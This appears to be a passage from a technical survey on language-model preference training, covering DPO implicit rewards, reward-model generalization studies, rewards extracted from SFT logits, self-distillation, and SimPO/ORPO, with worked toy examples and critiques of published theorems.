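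The comparisons also have to connect all the answers, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons. If people only compare AA with AB, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which should be 3. A model that gives AA a probability of 0.003 and AB 0.001 has the same loss as the optimal model, although it almost never writes the preferred answer. If AA wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as AB's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. A reward model with a separate number for each answer has the same two problems. In practice, the outcome depends on how each network generalizes from a limited set of comparisons.

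### Every model is optimal for its own log-ratio

Any model π is the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with reward β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model π_ref gives positive probability to every answer π can write. With this reward, the formula for the optimum multiplies π_ref by π/π_ref, which gives π with Z = 1. The result holds however π was trained. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes it as a lemma.

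Suppose a developer accidentally reverses the preference labels and gets a model that writes BB 97 percent of the time and each other answer 1 percent of the time. At β = 1, the implied reward is the log-ratio, which is 1.356 for BB and −3.219 for each other answer. The faulty model is optimal for this reward. The condition on the reference model holds for almost any two language models with the same vocabulary.

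As with the soft Q-value reading, the identity alone is therefore no evidence that a model has learned a reward. In the two-token example, the SFT model has the same log-ratios as the DPO model, although its training used no comparisons between answers.

For DPO, the log-ratio equals people's reward, up to an offset that depends only on the prompt, if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons connect all the answers, and training reaches the optimum. For SFT, the corresponding assumption is that demonstrators chose answers in proportion to π_ref exp(r/β), with the same reference model and β. This is a strong assumption because the demonstrators have probably never used the reference model.

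The other option is to test the log-ratio on something that training did not fit. The model with reversed labels would fail a check of its log-ratios against new, correctly labeled comparisons.

### Tests on new comparisons

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's log-ratio with an explicit reward model, a language model with an added layer that outputs one score for the whole answer. They trained both kinds of reward model on human or AI preferences, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher reward.

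On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, neither the implicit reward nor the explicit reward model was clearly better, with the explicit model more accurate in 52 percent of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 percent of experiments. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data in this way, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percent lower than the explicit model's on average and 7 percent lower at worst.

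The explicit reward also worked better for further training. Lin and colleagues had Gemma-2B write new answers, ranked them with one of the two rewards, and ran DPO on the ranked answers. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 10.09 to 13.86 percent with the explicit reward and to 11.13 percent with the implicit one. The two reward models had different learning rates and numbers of training passes, which may explain some of the difference.

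*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds using the same data, loss and starting model, changing only how the reward is computed. The table gives average accuracy in percent for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out comparisons | 75.2 | 64.6 |
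| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Held-out comparisons | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the subject did not. It did about ten points better when models trained on chat had to rank math and code, so it doesn't always generalize worse. Razin and colleagues leave explaining that advantage to future work.

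The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) covers a wider range of preferences. On it, the log-ratio of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.38, while three explicit reward models of similar size from the Skywork series averaged between 64.66 and 69.97. The models come from different projects and had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much of the gap comes from using a log-ratio.

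### Why new wording causes errors

Suppose a prompt has four one-token answers, "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never", each with probability 0.25, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". If training changes only the output layer, it raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". With β = 1, the implied reward is the log-ratio, and moving each of these logits by 1 gives "Yes" a reward of 0.760 and "No" −1.240. "Sure" and "Never" both get −0.240. Their logits are unchanged, but their probabilities fall because "Yes" gains more weight than "No" loses. The reward for "Sure" therefore falls to the same value as the reward for "Never", even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes".

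An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers h that the network uses internally to represent the prompt and answer. If training changes only the weights in this sum, one update changes the reward of a new answer y in proportion to

h(y) · ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) )

If the network represents "Sure" more like "Yes" than like "No", this product is positive and the reward for "Sure" rises.

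For the implicit reward, Razin and colleagues derive a similar sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from the training answer. Each pair's coefficient depends on the tokens themselves. It is positive if they are identical and can be negative if they differ, especially if each would also be likely in the other's place, as is often true of near-synonyms. When the coefficient is negative, raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of the other.

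The implicit reward provably ranks unseen one-token answers with exactly 50 percent accuracy throughout training if the model's internal representations stay fixed. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its representations separate good answers from bad ones. One-token answers and fixed representations are unrealistic assumptions, but the predicted weakness also appeared in experiments that used longer answers and trained all the parameters.

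In one such test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100 percent, while the implicit models scored about 2 percent. The implicit reward was almost always higher for the wrong answer, as expected if the coefficients are negative.

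Two other differences did not explain the gap. Explicit models kept their advantage when they also used the representations of intermediate tokens, and implicit models still did worse when the reference model was removed.

### When two stages give the same model as one

Even if an explicit reward model ranks answers better than a log-ratio, RL on that reward doesn't, in theory, have to produce a better language model than DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods return the same model if their reward and policy classes match. The classes match if the candidate rewards are exactly the log-probabilities of the candidate policies.

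In the simplest version, with no reference model and β = 1, fitting the reward by maximum likelihood selects the log-probability of some policy π̂. Fitting a policy directly would select the same π̂, because the candidates and the loss are the same. The second stage finds the policy that maximizes the average of log π̂ plus entropy, which is π̂ again because every model is optimal for its own log-probability. The two stages therefore produce the same policy as direct fitting, even though this optimality did not help identify a reward.

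The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, even if they don't cover all the answers, but it assumes exact optimization. With a reference model, the policy class must also contain the best policies in function space.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison and the model's own answer as the loser. With a linear loss, SPIN's expected gradient equals SFT's at every parameter value, because the extra term in SPIN's gradient is the average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers, which is always zero.

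### Why online training still did better

Swamy and colleagues then trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Offline DPO used a fixed set of human comparisons. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons and had started from the same SFT model. Both methods used the same optimizer and settings, which rules out many ordinary reasons for a difference. (Studies of this question more often compare DPO with PPO, which changes the optimizer too.)

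GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries more often, with a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. This gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used fewer human comparisons. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

The improvement is puzzling because online training added no human judgments. The reward model can contain no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the comparisons, and the new summaries cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations:

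| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO fails to keep the model close to its reference. | Both methods used the same regularizer, and in other studies an added KL penalty did not fully close the gap. |
| Extra samples make the optimization easier. | Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate. |
| Reward models make better use of varied data. | Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from one SFT model. |

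They don't claim to have ruled these out completely. In the last test, for example, online training that started from the SFT model did only as well as offline DPO.

Another explanation is that explicit reward models generalize better. They did have the highest validation accuracy, followed by summed log-probabilities without a reference model and then DPO's log-ratio. The order was the same when each reward was used to select the best of many sampled summaries. But this does not explain why models with the same starting point and training data should generalize differently.

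Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, where recognizing a good answer is simpler than writing one. They suggest that networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model finds a simple reward, and RL then finds the optimal policy for it. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly. They prove that, if the policies involved can be represented exactly, the two-stage method is maximum likelihood restricted to policies optimal for simple rewards. Restricting the reward class offers the same advantage in inverse RL, but here the restriction comes from how networks learn, so nobody has to specify it.

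The explanation predicts that online training should stop helping when the gap disappears. Swamy and colleagues tried to remove the gap in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing one much easier. Online training then improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary. Evaluating a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

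Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement with any method. ROUGE-L scores depend on the wording of a reference summary that the reward model isn't given, so its rankings are probably poor. Under most theories, training on poor rankings wouldn't help. A stronger test would hold answer length and reward model accuracy constant and vary only how hard it is to write a good answer.

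In a separate test, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer selected summaries almost as well as a reward model as large as the summarizer. This is more direct evidence that recognizing a good summary is fairly simple in this task.

### Verifying answers without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank correct answers above incorrect ones without the model learning to generate correct answers reliably. This contradicts the suggestion, based on the generation-verification gap, that implicit rewards rank poorly because the model also has to learn to generate good answers. The implicit reward can put every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model is right once in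 a billion attempts, the fine-tuned model could rank every answer correctly and still be right only about once in 45,000 attempts.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. An implicit reward model built on Pythia-1B distinguished correct from incorrect routes in new networks with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit model. But the implicit model generated no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

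Both papers accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why RLHF produces better language models than DPO. Razin and colleagues do not accept that it also explains why explicit reward models rank answers better, but Swamy and colleagues do. They argue that a log-ratio is harder to learn because it behaves like a soft Q-function, which has to account for everything that may follow each token. The Hamiltonian-cycle result is evidence against this argument as a general rule, but one artificial task cannot show whether it holds for summaries.

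### Self-distillation as inverse RL

A single model can also supply both probabilities in a log-ratio. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt x together with a demonstration c, while the student receives only the prompt. The student writes an answer y, and its reward is

r(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π_k(y | x)

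where π_k is the current student. An answer gets a high reward if adding the demonstration to the prompt makes it much more likely.

Shenfeld and colleagues interpret this as inverse RL. They start from KL-regularized RL with the current student as the reference model and solve for the reward, as in DPO. The formula contains the optimal next policy, which is unknown, so they assume that the teacher approximates it. Any teacher is optimal at β = 1 for the reward defined by its own log-ratio to the student, so only the assumption connects that reward to what the demonstrator wanted. The method relies on the model to interpret each demonstration correctly, whereas maximum-entropy inverse RL searches for a reward that explains the demonstrations.

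They show that the policy gradient for this reward equals the gradient that reduces KL(student, teacher), but only at the current student. If the student is the uniform model of the two-token example and the teacher matches the SFT solution, the rewards are the log-ratios in this section's first table. RL on these fixed rewards without a penalty would end with a student that always writes AA. If the rewards are updated as the student changes, or if a KL penalty toward the original student is added with β = 1, training ends at the teacher's distribution.

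To test their assumption, Shenfeld and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a set of tool-use problems. It solved 42 percent without demonstrations and 100 percent with them. The high score is unsurprising, since each demonstration contained the right tool call. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them, which is more informative than the score.

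The optimal policy should also stay close to the current model. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT, but this doesn't show that the teacher is as close as possible. A policy that is always right must have a divergence of at least −log 0.42 ≈ 0.87 nats from one that is right 42 percent of the time. The reported 0.68 is below this minimum, so the figures cannot all describe whole answers sampled in the same way. For example, the divergence may be an average per token, or the accuracy may come from greedy decoding.

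The method used in most experiments also differs from the derivation. Forward KL worked better than reverse KL, and the teacher used a moving average of the student's parameters. The results therefore support the training method more than they support its interpretation as inverse RL.

After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on facts about natural disasters in 2025, it answered 89 percent of direct questions fully correctly with self-distillation and 80 percent with SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98 and 80 percent. On tool use, students trained on their own answers did better than students trained on a fixed set of the same teacher's answers. Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT.

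Larger models benefited more from self-distillation, as one would expect if the reward comes from a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. On science questions, self-distillation scored below SFT at 3 billion parameters, four points above it at 7 billion, and seven points above it at 14 billion.

The assumption fails when a demonstration raises the probability of phrases that no demonstrator wanted, because the log-ratio still rewards them. Some students, for example, began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although their prompts contained no text to refer to. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed these phrases by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens, which they describe as a heuristic fix.

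## Token rewards extracted from a model trained on demonstrations

A log-ratio reward requires two models, but the soft Bellman equation can turn the logits of a single SFT model into a reward for every token. Two papers from 2025 propose running RL on rewards extracted from models trained on demonstrations. Both start from inverse soft Q-learning, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) developed in *IQ-Learn*, mainly for simulated robots and video games.

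### Inverse soft Q-learning

Garg and colleagues avoid running RL separately for every candidate reward. With β = 1 and a penalty ψ on the reward, they start from

maximize over r, minimize over π: E_demonstrations[ r ] − E_π[ r ] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Apart from the penalty, this is the maximum-entropy objective from earlier with its sign reversed.

The first step replaces the reward with a Q-function. For a fixed policy π, let Q(s, a) be the total reward and entropy from taking action a in state s and then following π, and let V_π(s) be the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) over actions drawn from π. Each reward has exactly one Q-function, and the reward equals Q(s, a) minus the discounted average of V_π at the next state.

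The second step uses the fact that E_π[ r ] + H(π) is everything the policy collects from the start, which is V_π at the prompt. For text with γ = 1 and no penalty, the objective becomes

E_demonstrations[ Σ_t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V_π(s_{t+1}) ) − V_π(s_1) ]

Every V_π in the objective has a minus sign, so the minimizing policy makes each one as large as possible. The Boltzmann policy for Q does this in every state at once, so V_π becomes the ordinary soft value V and only Q remains to be fitted. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q and extend the argument to the penalties they use.

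### Why the objective reduces to SFT

Moving each value one place along the answer turns the sum into

Σ_t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) ) = Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

which is the SFT objective. This is the return decomposition again, now with Q as the unknown. For the answer AA in the two-token example, with the reward given at the end, the first grouping is (ln 8 − ln 8) + (ln 6 − 0) − ln 10 and the second is (ln 8 − ln 10) + (ln 6 − ln 8). Both equal ln 0.6.

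A discount factor γ below 1 would multiply the log-probability of the t-th token by γ^(t−1). At γ = 0.95, the hundredth token would have a weight of 0.006, so weighting all tokens equally requires γ = 1.

For training on a fixed dataset, Garg and colleagues already wrote the loss as the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty proportional to the squared reward on demonstrated actions. A strongly convex penalty gives their problem a unique reward. Removing the penalty leaves SFT, whose loss doesn't change when the same constant is added to all the logits at a position, so the reward is determined only up to shaping.

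The learned reward had a reported correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. This result comes from the penalized method, so it isn't evidence about rewards extracted from an SFT model.

### Likelihood plus a temporal-difference term

Wulfmeier and colleagues kept the penalty and rewrote the loss for each demonstrated token as

λ ( V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ V(s′) )² − log π(a | s)

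The expression in parentheses is the token's reward. It is a temporal difference, meaning that it compares the values of successive states. Setting λ to 0 gives SFT.

A positive λ pulls every demonstrated token's reward toward zero, and a zero reward makes the uniform model optimal. With γ = 1, the best two-token model generates AA with probability 0.556 at λ = 0.1 and 0.396 at λ = 1, compared with 0.6 under SFT.

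In long texts, this effect mostly disappears in function space. If a context occurs once in the data, setting V(s) to γV(s′) − log π(a | s) makes the penalty zero for any policy, so the optimum for that context is the same as under SFT. A real network can't set each value independently because all contexts share its parameters, so any benefit has to come from how the penalty changes generalization.

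The penalty seems to help. On English-to-German translation, SFT scored 32.34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Seven positive values of λ between 0.05 and 1 all scored higher, from 33.69 to 35.68, with no clear trend. On small subsets of a summarization dataset, SFT overfitted and the penalized method did not. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT did not prevent the overfitting, which suggests that the penalty does more than flatten the model's output distribution.

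Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the extracted rewards correlate with answer quality. They summed the rewards for each sampled answer and computed the rank correlation between these sums and a task metric. In this experiment, the penalized models also trained on some of their own answers.

| Task and metric | Reward from penalized model | Reward from SFT logits |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
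| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Math, accuracy with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The last column shows poor results for SFT logits as a reward, but the correlation is an unfair test because it pools answers to different prompts. The SFT total is log π(y | x) + V(x), and training leaves V(x) free, so random offsets between prompts could hide a good ranking within each prompt.

### A reward from any next-token model

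Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that every model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. Their proof takes the unpenalized objective, observes that it is maximum likelihood, and concludes that the logits solve it. They call the resulting reward endogenous:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here α is the temperature. Ranking complete answers to one prompt by this reward is therefore the same as ranking them by probability.

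The first theorem bounds the error in predicted preferences. It assumes that the demonstrators are optimal for the true reward plus α times entropy, and that people compare answers by the same reward under the Bradley–Terry model. Let ε be the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any context, and let H be the length of the answer in tokens. The predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another is off by at most αHε/2. With α = 1, ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 0.5.

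For a model trained on web text, the assumption about demonstrators implies that common text is good text. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful answers that fit its learned patterns.

### The bound for later RL

The second theorem compares the SFT model with a model trained by RL on the endogenous reward. The SFT model's true reward falls short of the demonstrators' by at most a multiple of H²ε, the usual form of bound for behavioral cloning. The bound for the RL model is a multiple of Hε. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that RL corrects errors that accumulate over the answer.

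That conclusion doesn't follow, because both results are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on one model's error doesn't show that its actual error is smaller. The difference between the bounds also depends on leaving entropy out of the error. The theorem assumes demonstrators who maximize reward *plus entropy*. By that measure, the SFT model's shortfall is exactly α KL(model, demonstrators), which is at most αHε, so the SFT model has a linear bound too.

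The RL step also leaves out entropy. Suppose ε = 0, so that the SFT model copies the demonstrators perfectly and has no errors to correct. In the two-token example, its average reward is 1.214. RL without an entropy bonus produces a model that always writes AA, with a reward of 1.792. This is higher than the demonstrators' average reward because they gave up some reward for variety.

As with DFT, this is an improvement if the other answers were mistakes but not if they were equally good, and the model's probabilities alone don't show which is the case.

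### A reward relative to an earlier checkpoint

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove the same equivalence between SFT and unpenalized IQ-Learn. They then argue that the reward is at least as reliable as the policy. If the penalty ψ is strongly convex with constant μ, the error in the reward is at most 1/μ times the error in how often the policy visits each state-action pair.

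This second result doesn't apply to SFT, because the equivalence requires dropping the penalty. Another problem is that the proof assumes the optimal policy matches the demonstrators exactly, which forces the gradient of ψ to be zero at the true reward. With a squared penalty, the true reward would then have to be zero everywhere. Normally the penalty moves the policy away from the demonstrators, as in the two-token model at λ = 1.

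Their training method uses a different reward from the one in the equivalence. Using log π alone favors short answers, since every extra token adds a negative number. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under an earlier checkpoint, saved after half of the SFT examples:

r(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

This reward is the log-ratio of a token's probability under the fully trained model to its probability under a half-trained reference model, so it is high for tokens that became more likely during the second half of training. The model then generates answers to the same prompts, and a policy-gradient method trains it to increase the total reward.

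They also show that the gain in true reward from optimizing this proxy is at least the gain in proxy reward minus 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the proxy gain would have to exceed 20 to guarantee any improvement in true reward.

### What optimizing such a reward can add

Suppose RL uses log π as the reward, where π is the SFT model from the two-token example. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the optimal policy is π itself, as it is for any model whose log-probability is used as the reward. If a KL penalty toward π replaces the bonus, the optimal policy is proportional to π^(1 + 1/β), which is π² at β = 1. Without either term, the optimal policy always writes AA.

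The checkpoint reward also depends on which checkpoint is used. Suppose checkpoint 1 gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose checkpoint 2, which learned the common answer too strongly at first, gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Reward | Regularizer | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | Entropy, β = 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
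| log π | KL toward π, β = 1 | 0.857 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| log π | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log π minus checkpoint 1 | KL toward π, β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| log π minus checkpoint 2 | KL toward π, β = 1 | 0.462 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.179 |

All five rows start from the same SFT model, and RL adds no observations of the demonstrators, so the rows differ only because of the regularizer and the checkpoint. With checkpoint 2 and no penalty, the model would write only BA and BB, the two rarest demonstrations. If both models had fitted their data exactly, the log-ratio would reflect only chance differences between the first half of the dataset and the whole.

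The RL model may still be useful. A sharper model can be better, and an undertrained network may benefit from moving further in the direction SFT was taking it. But methods that need less compute might have the same effect. Sampling each token from π at a temperature of 0.5 gives AA a probability of 0.847 without any training, close to the 0.857 from RL.

Li, Xu and colleagues say that repeating their procedure brings no further gain, because the new model is already optimal for its own reward. This is true for RL without a regularizer, but with a KL penalty toward the latest model at β = 1, a second round would raise AA from 0.857 to 0.986.

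### The reported gains

On RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2 percent, compared with 70.1 for the best explicitly trained reward model in the comparison. The endogenous reward was strong on chat (84.7) and much weaker on math (56.7), code (53.2) and the benchmark's hard pairs (49.4), where guessing would give 50. The logits therefore contain useful information about quality. That information didn't necessarily come from next-token prediction, though, because Qwen's developers had also trained this model on preferences.

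Li, Xu and colleagues then ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own endogenous reward. Its average over five math benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva Math, from 12.1 to 22.8. In the one pair of answers they print, the original model starts writing Python code and fails, while the trained model gives a clear solution. Sharpening could plausibly produce this change.

The experiment doesn't quite test the theory, however, because it discounts the reward by 5 percent with each token. The first 14 tokens therefore have about half the total weight. The discount also keeps the soft values from cancelling, so the score depends on constants in the logits that next-token training doesn't determine. A comparison with plain log-probability, discounted in the same way, would show whether these constants help or hurt.

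Li, Vu and colleagues found instead that their method worked best without discounting (γ = 1). They trained four base models on 100,000 demonstrations and had GPT-4o compare each RL model's answers with those of its SFT model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, where 50 means no difference.

| Base model | Checkpoint reward on each token | Same total, paid at the end | log π_SFT on each token |
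|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

The last column shows that training on log π_SFT didn't improve the models, even though the equivalence theorem supports it as a reward. Its win rates ranged from 40.3 to 50.6 across three benchmarks. The gains depend on subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability, a step the theorem doesn't cover.

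The middle column is relevant to the claim that SFT learns a *dense* reward, one that gives each token its own credit. At γ = 1, giving the total reward at the end produces the same expected policy gradient as giving it token by token, so any difference between the two columns comes from noise and other details of training. The difference was small for three models and large for Mistral.

Another ablation, in which Li, Vu and colleagues used the reward log π_SFT(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′), is harder to explain. Summed over a response, this reward differs from log π_SFT only by an offset that depends on the prompt, so the two should have the same optimum. But training with it scored 8 to 14 points higher than training with log π_SFT. The values may have made the gradients less noisy, or this run may also have subtracted the checkpoint's log-probability, although the formula given for it does not.

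On the LIMA prompts, the RL model kept its lead over the SFT model when the researchers varied the sampling temperature of both models together, and the lead was slightly smaller at temperature 1. This counts against simple sharpening, because if RL had only lowered each token's effective temperature, the lead should have been largest at temperature 1, where the SFT model's samples are noisiest.

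### Separating a learned reward from sharpening

A fair comparison with RL would improve the SFT model as much as possible without reward learning, by choosing its best sampling temperature, trying beam search, and picking the most probable of several sampled answers. For the checkpoint reward, developers could also continue SFT for longer, or extrapolate directly by sampling from logits equal to twice the final model's logits minus the checkpoint's. If RL does no better than these baselines, there is little reason to say that it used a learned reward.

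Another control would use as the reward a log-ratio between two checkpoints from SFT on unrelated demonstrations. This reward should not help if the method works by recovering what the original demonstrators wanted. The comparison would also need answers matched for length, because a judge may simply prefer longer ones.

On math problems, comparing accuracy at different numbers of attempts can help identify sharpening. Sharpening increases the frequency of answers the model already gives, so it should raise accuracy on the first attempt but do little for accuracy over hundreds of attempts, or even reduce it.

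The most direct test would use prompts that the SFT model sometimes answers correctly, but for which its most common answer is wrong. Training on the extracted reward would improve accuracy on these prompts if the reward captured correctness and not just frequency, whereas sharpening alone would reduce it.

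## SimPO and ORPO, which drop the reference model

DPO scores an answer by the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained model and a reference model, so training needs both models. SimPO and ORPO, two methods from 2024, learn from the same kind of comparisons but drop the reference model. Their scores use only the trained model's probabilities, averaged over the answer's tokens.

### The two losses

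Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the reward of an answer y with |y| tokens as

r(y) = (β/|y|) log π(y)

For a comparison that y_w won and y_l lost, the loss is

−log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − γ )

The target margin γ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β s ( ∇ log π(y_w)/|y_w| − ∇ log π(y_l)/|y_l| ), where s = σ( r(y_l) − r(y_w) + γ )

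The weight s is 0.5 when the winner leads by exactly γ, and it shrinks as the lead grows. The margin is a soft target, because pairs past it still train the model, but less than pairs short of it.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a problem with SFT. They trained a small model only on the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, and the log-probability of the rejected answers rose about as much. ORPO adds a penalty to SFT to prevent this. Let P(y) = π(y)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and let odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)). The loss is

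−log P(y_w) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) )

The first term is SFT on the winner, so ORPO needs no separate SFT stage. The second term moves the parameters in the direction

λδ ( ∇ log P(y_w)/(1 − P(y_w)) − ∇ log P(y_l)/(1 − P(y_l)) )

where δ = 1/(1 + odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)) is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Hong and colleagues write that dividing by 1 − P amplifies the gradient when P is low. It does the opposite: the factor is 1.1 at P = 0.1 and 10 at P = 0.9.

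### Three scores that disagree

Suppose answer 1 has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −8, compared with −10 under the reference model. Answer 2 has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −12, compared with −11 under the reference.

| Score | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −8 | −12 | Answer 1 |
| Log-ratio to the reference | 2 | −1 | Answer 1 |
| Average log-probability | −0.8 | −0.6 | Answer 2 |

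ORPO's log-odds are −0.20 and 0.20, so answer 2 ranks higher here too. The log-odds and the average always give the same ranking because both increase with P.

If people preferred answer 1, DPO at β = 0.1 would already rank the pair correctly and weight it 0.43, while SimPO at β = 2 and γ = 1 would rank it wrongly and weight it 0.80. Because SimPO divides by length, each token of the longer answer also has half as much influence as each token of the shorter one. In DPO every token counts equally, so longer answers contribute more to the update.

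The main argument for SimPO's score is that it matches the score that guides generation. Meng and colleagues found that almost half of the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by log-ratio were in the wrong order by average log-probability. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a later preference method, gives the same reason for using the average. SimPO's score matches beam search that ranks texts by average log-probability. But ordinary sampling depends on the total log-probability, and this model would write answer 1 about 55 times as often as answer 2. Meng and colleagues used sampling on one of their main benchmarks and greedy decoding on another.

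Padding can also raise the average. If answer 1 continued with ten predictable tokens, each with probability 0.9, its average would rise from −0.8 to −0.45, above answer 2's. Padding adds little to a log-ratio, because the reference model usually gives the same tokens high probability too.

### The RL problem behind SimPO's reward

Without the margin and the division by length, SimPO's reward is β log π. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives this simplified form from entropy-regularized RL, just as DPO is derived from KL-regularized RL. The offset is again β log Z, which cancels as in DPO.

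Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference. That reference has to give every complete answer equal probability, which is possible only if answers have a maximum length. A model that picks every *token* uniformly gives long answers far less probability than short ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000, using that model as the reference would add 10.4 per token to the log-ratio and favor answer 2 by about 100.

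Every answer in the two-token example is two tokens long, so dividing by length only halves β. If people choose between answers by the reward given at the end, SimPO with β = 2 and no margin recovers the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 from their choices.

When lengths differ, the usual optimality argument fails. If the normalizer is 1, SimPO's definition implies

log π(y) = |y| r(y)/β

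With β = 1 and the example's rewards of −0.8 and −0.6, answer 1 is 55 times as likely as answer 2. Adding 1 to both rewards and normalizing again makes answer 2 about 400 times as likely as answer 1. In entropy-regularized RL, adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt cannot change the optimal policy, so this formula does not describe that policy.

Published accounts of this point are inconsistent. Çağatan and Akgün state that length normalization and the margin do not follow from their derivation. But they also call SimPO equivalent to maximum-entropy RL "augmented" with both, and describe the normalization as a temperature that varies with length. Under that description, the offset becomes (β/|y|) log Z, which no longer cancels between answers of different lengths. *ConfPO* (2025), a variant of SimPO, instead adds the same offset, β log Z(x), to the normalized reward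 at every length, without deriving it from an RL problem.

A common offset does exist for a different problem:

maximize over π: E_π[ r(y) − (β/|y|) log π(y) + β/|y| ]

Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability equal to a common constant λ₀ gives

r(y) = (β/|y|) log π(y) + λ₀

This is SimPO's reward plus a prompt offset. SimPO without a margin therefore corresponds to RL with an entropy bonus averaged over tokens and a small bonus for short answers. At β = 2, the bonus for short answers is 0.2 for a 10-token answer and 0.005 for a 400-token answer. The model's logits are still soft Q-values, but for the reward |y|(r − λ₀)/β rather than r.

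In this problem, β = 2 is a weak restraint. A reward difference of 0.1 between two 400-token answers makes the better-rewarded one about 485 million times as likely as the other.

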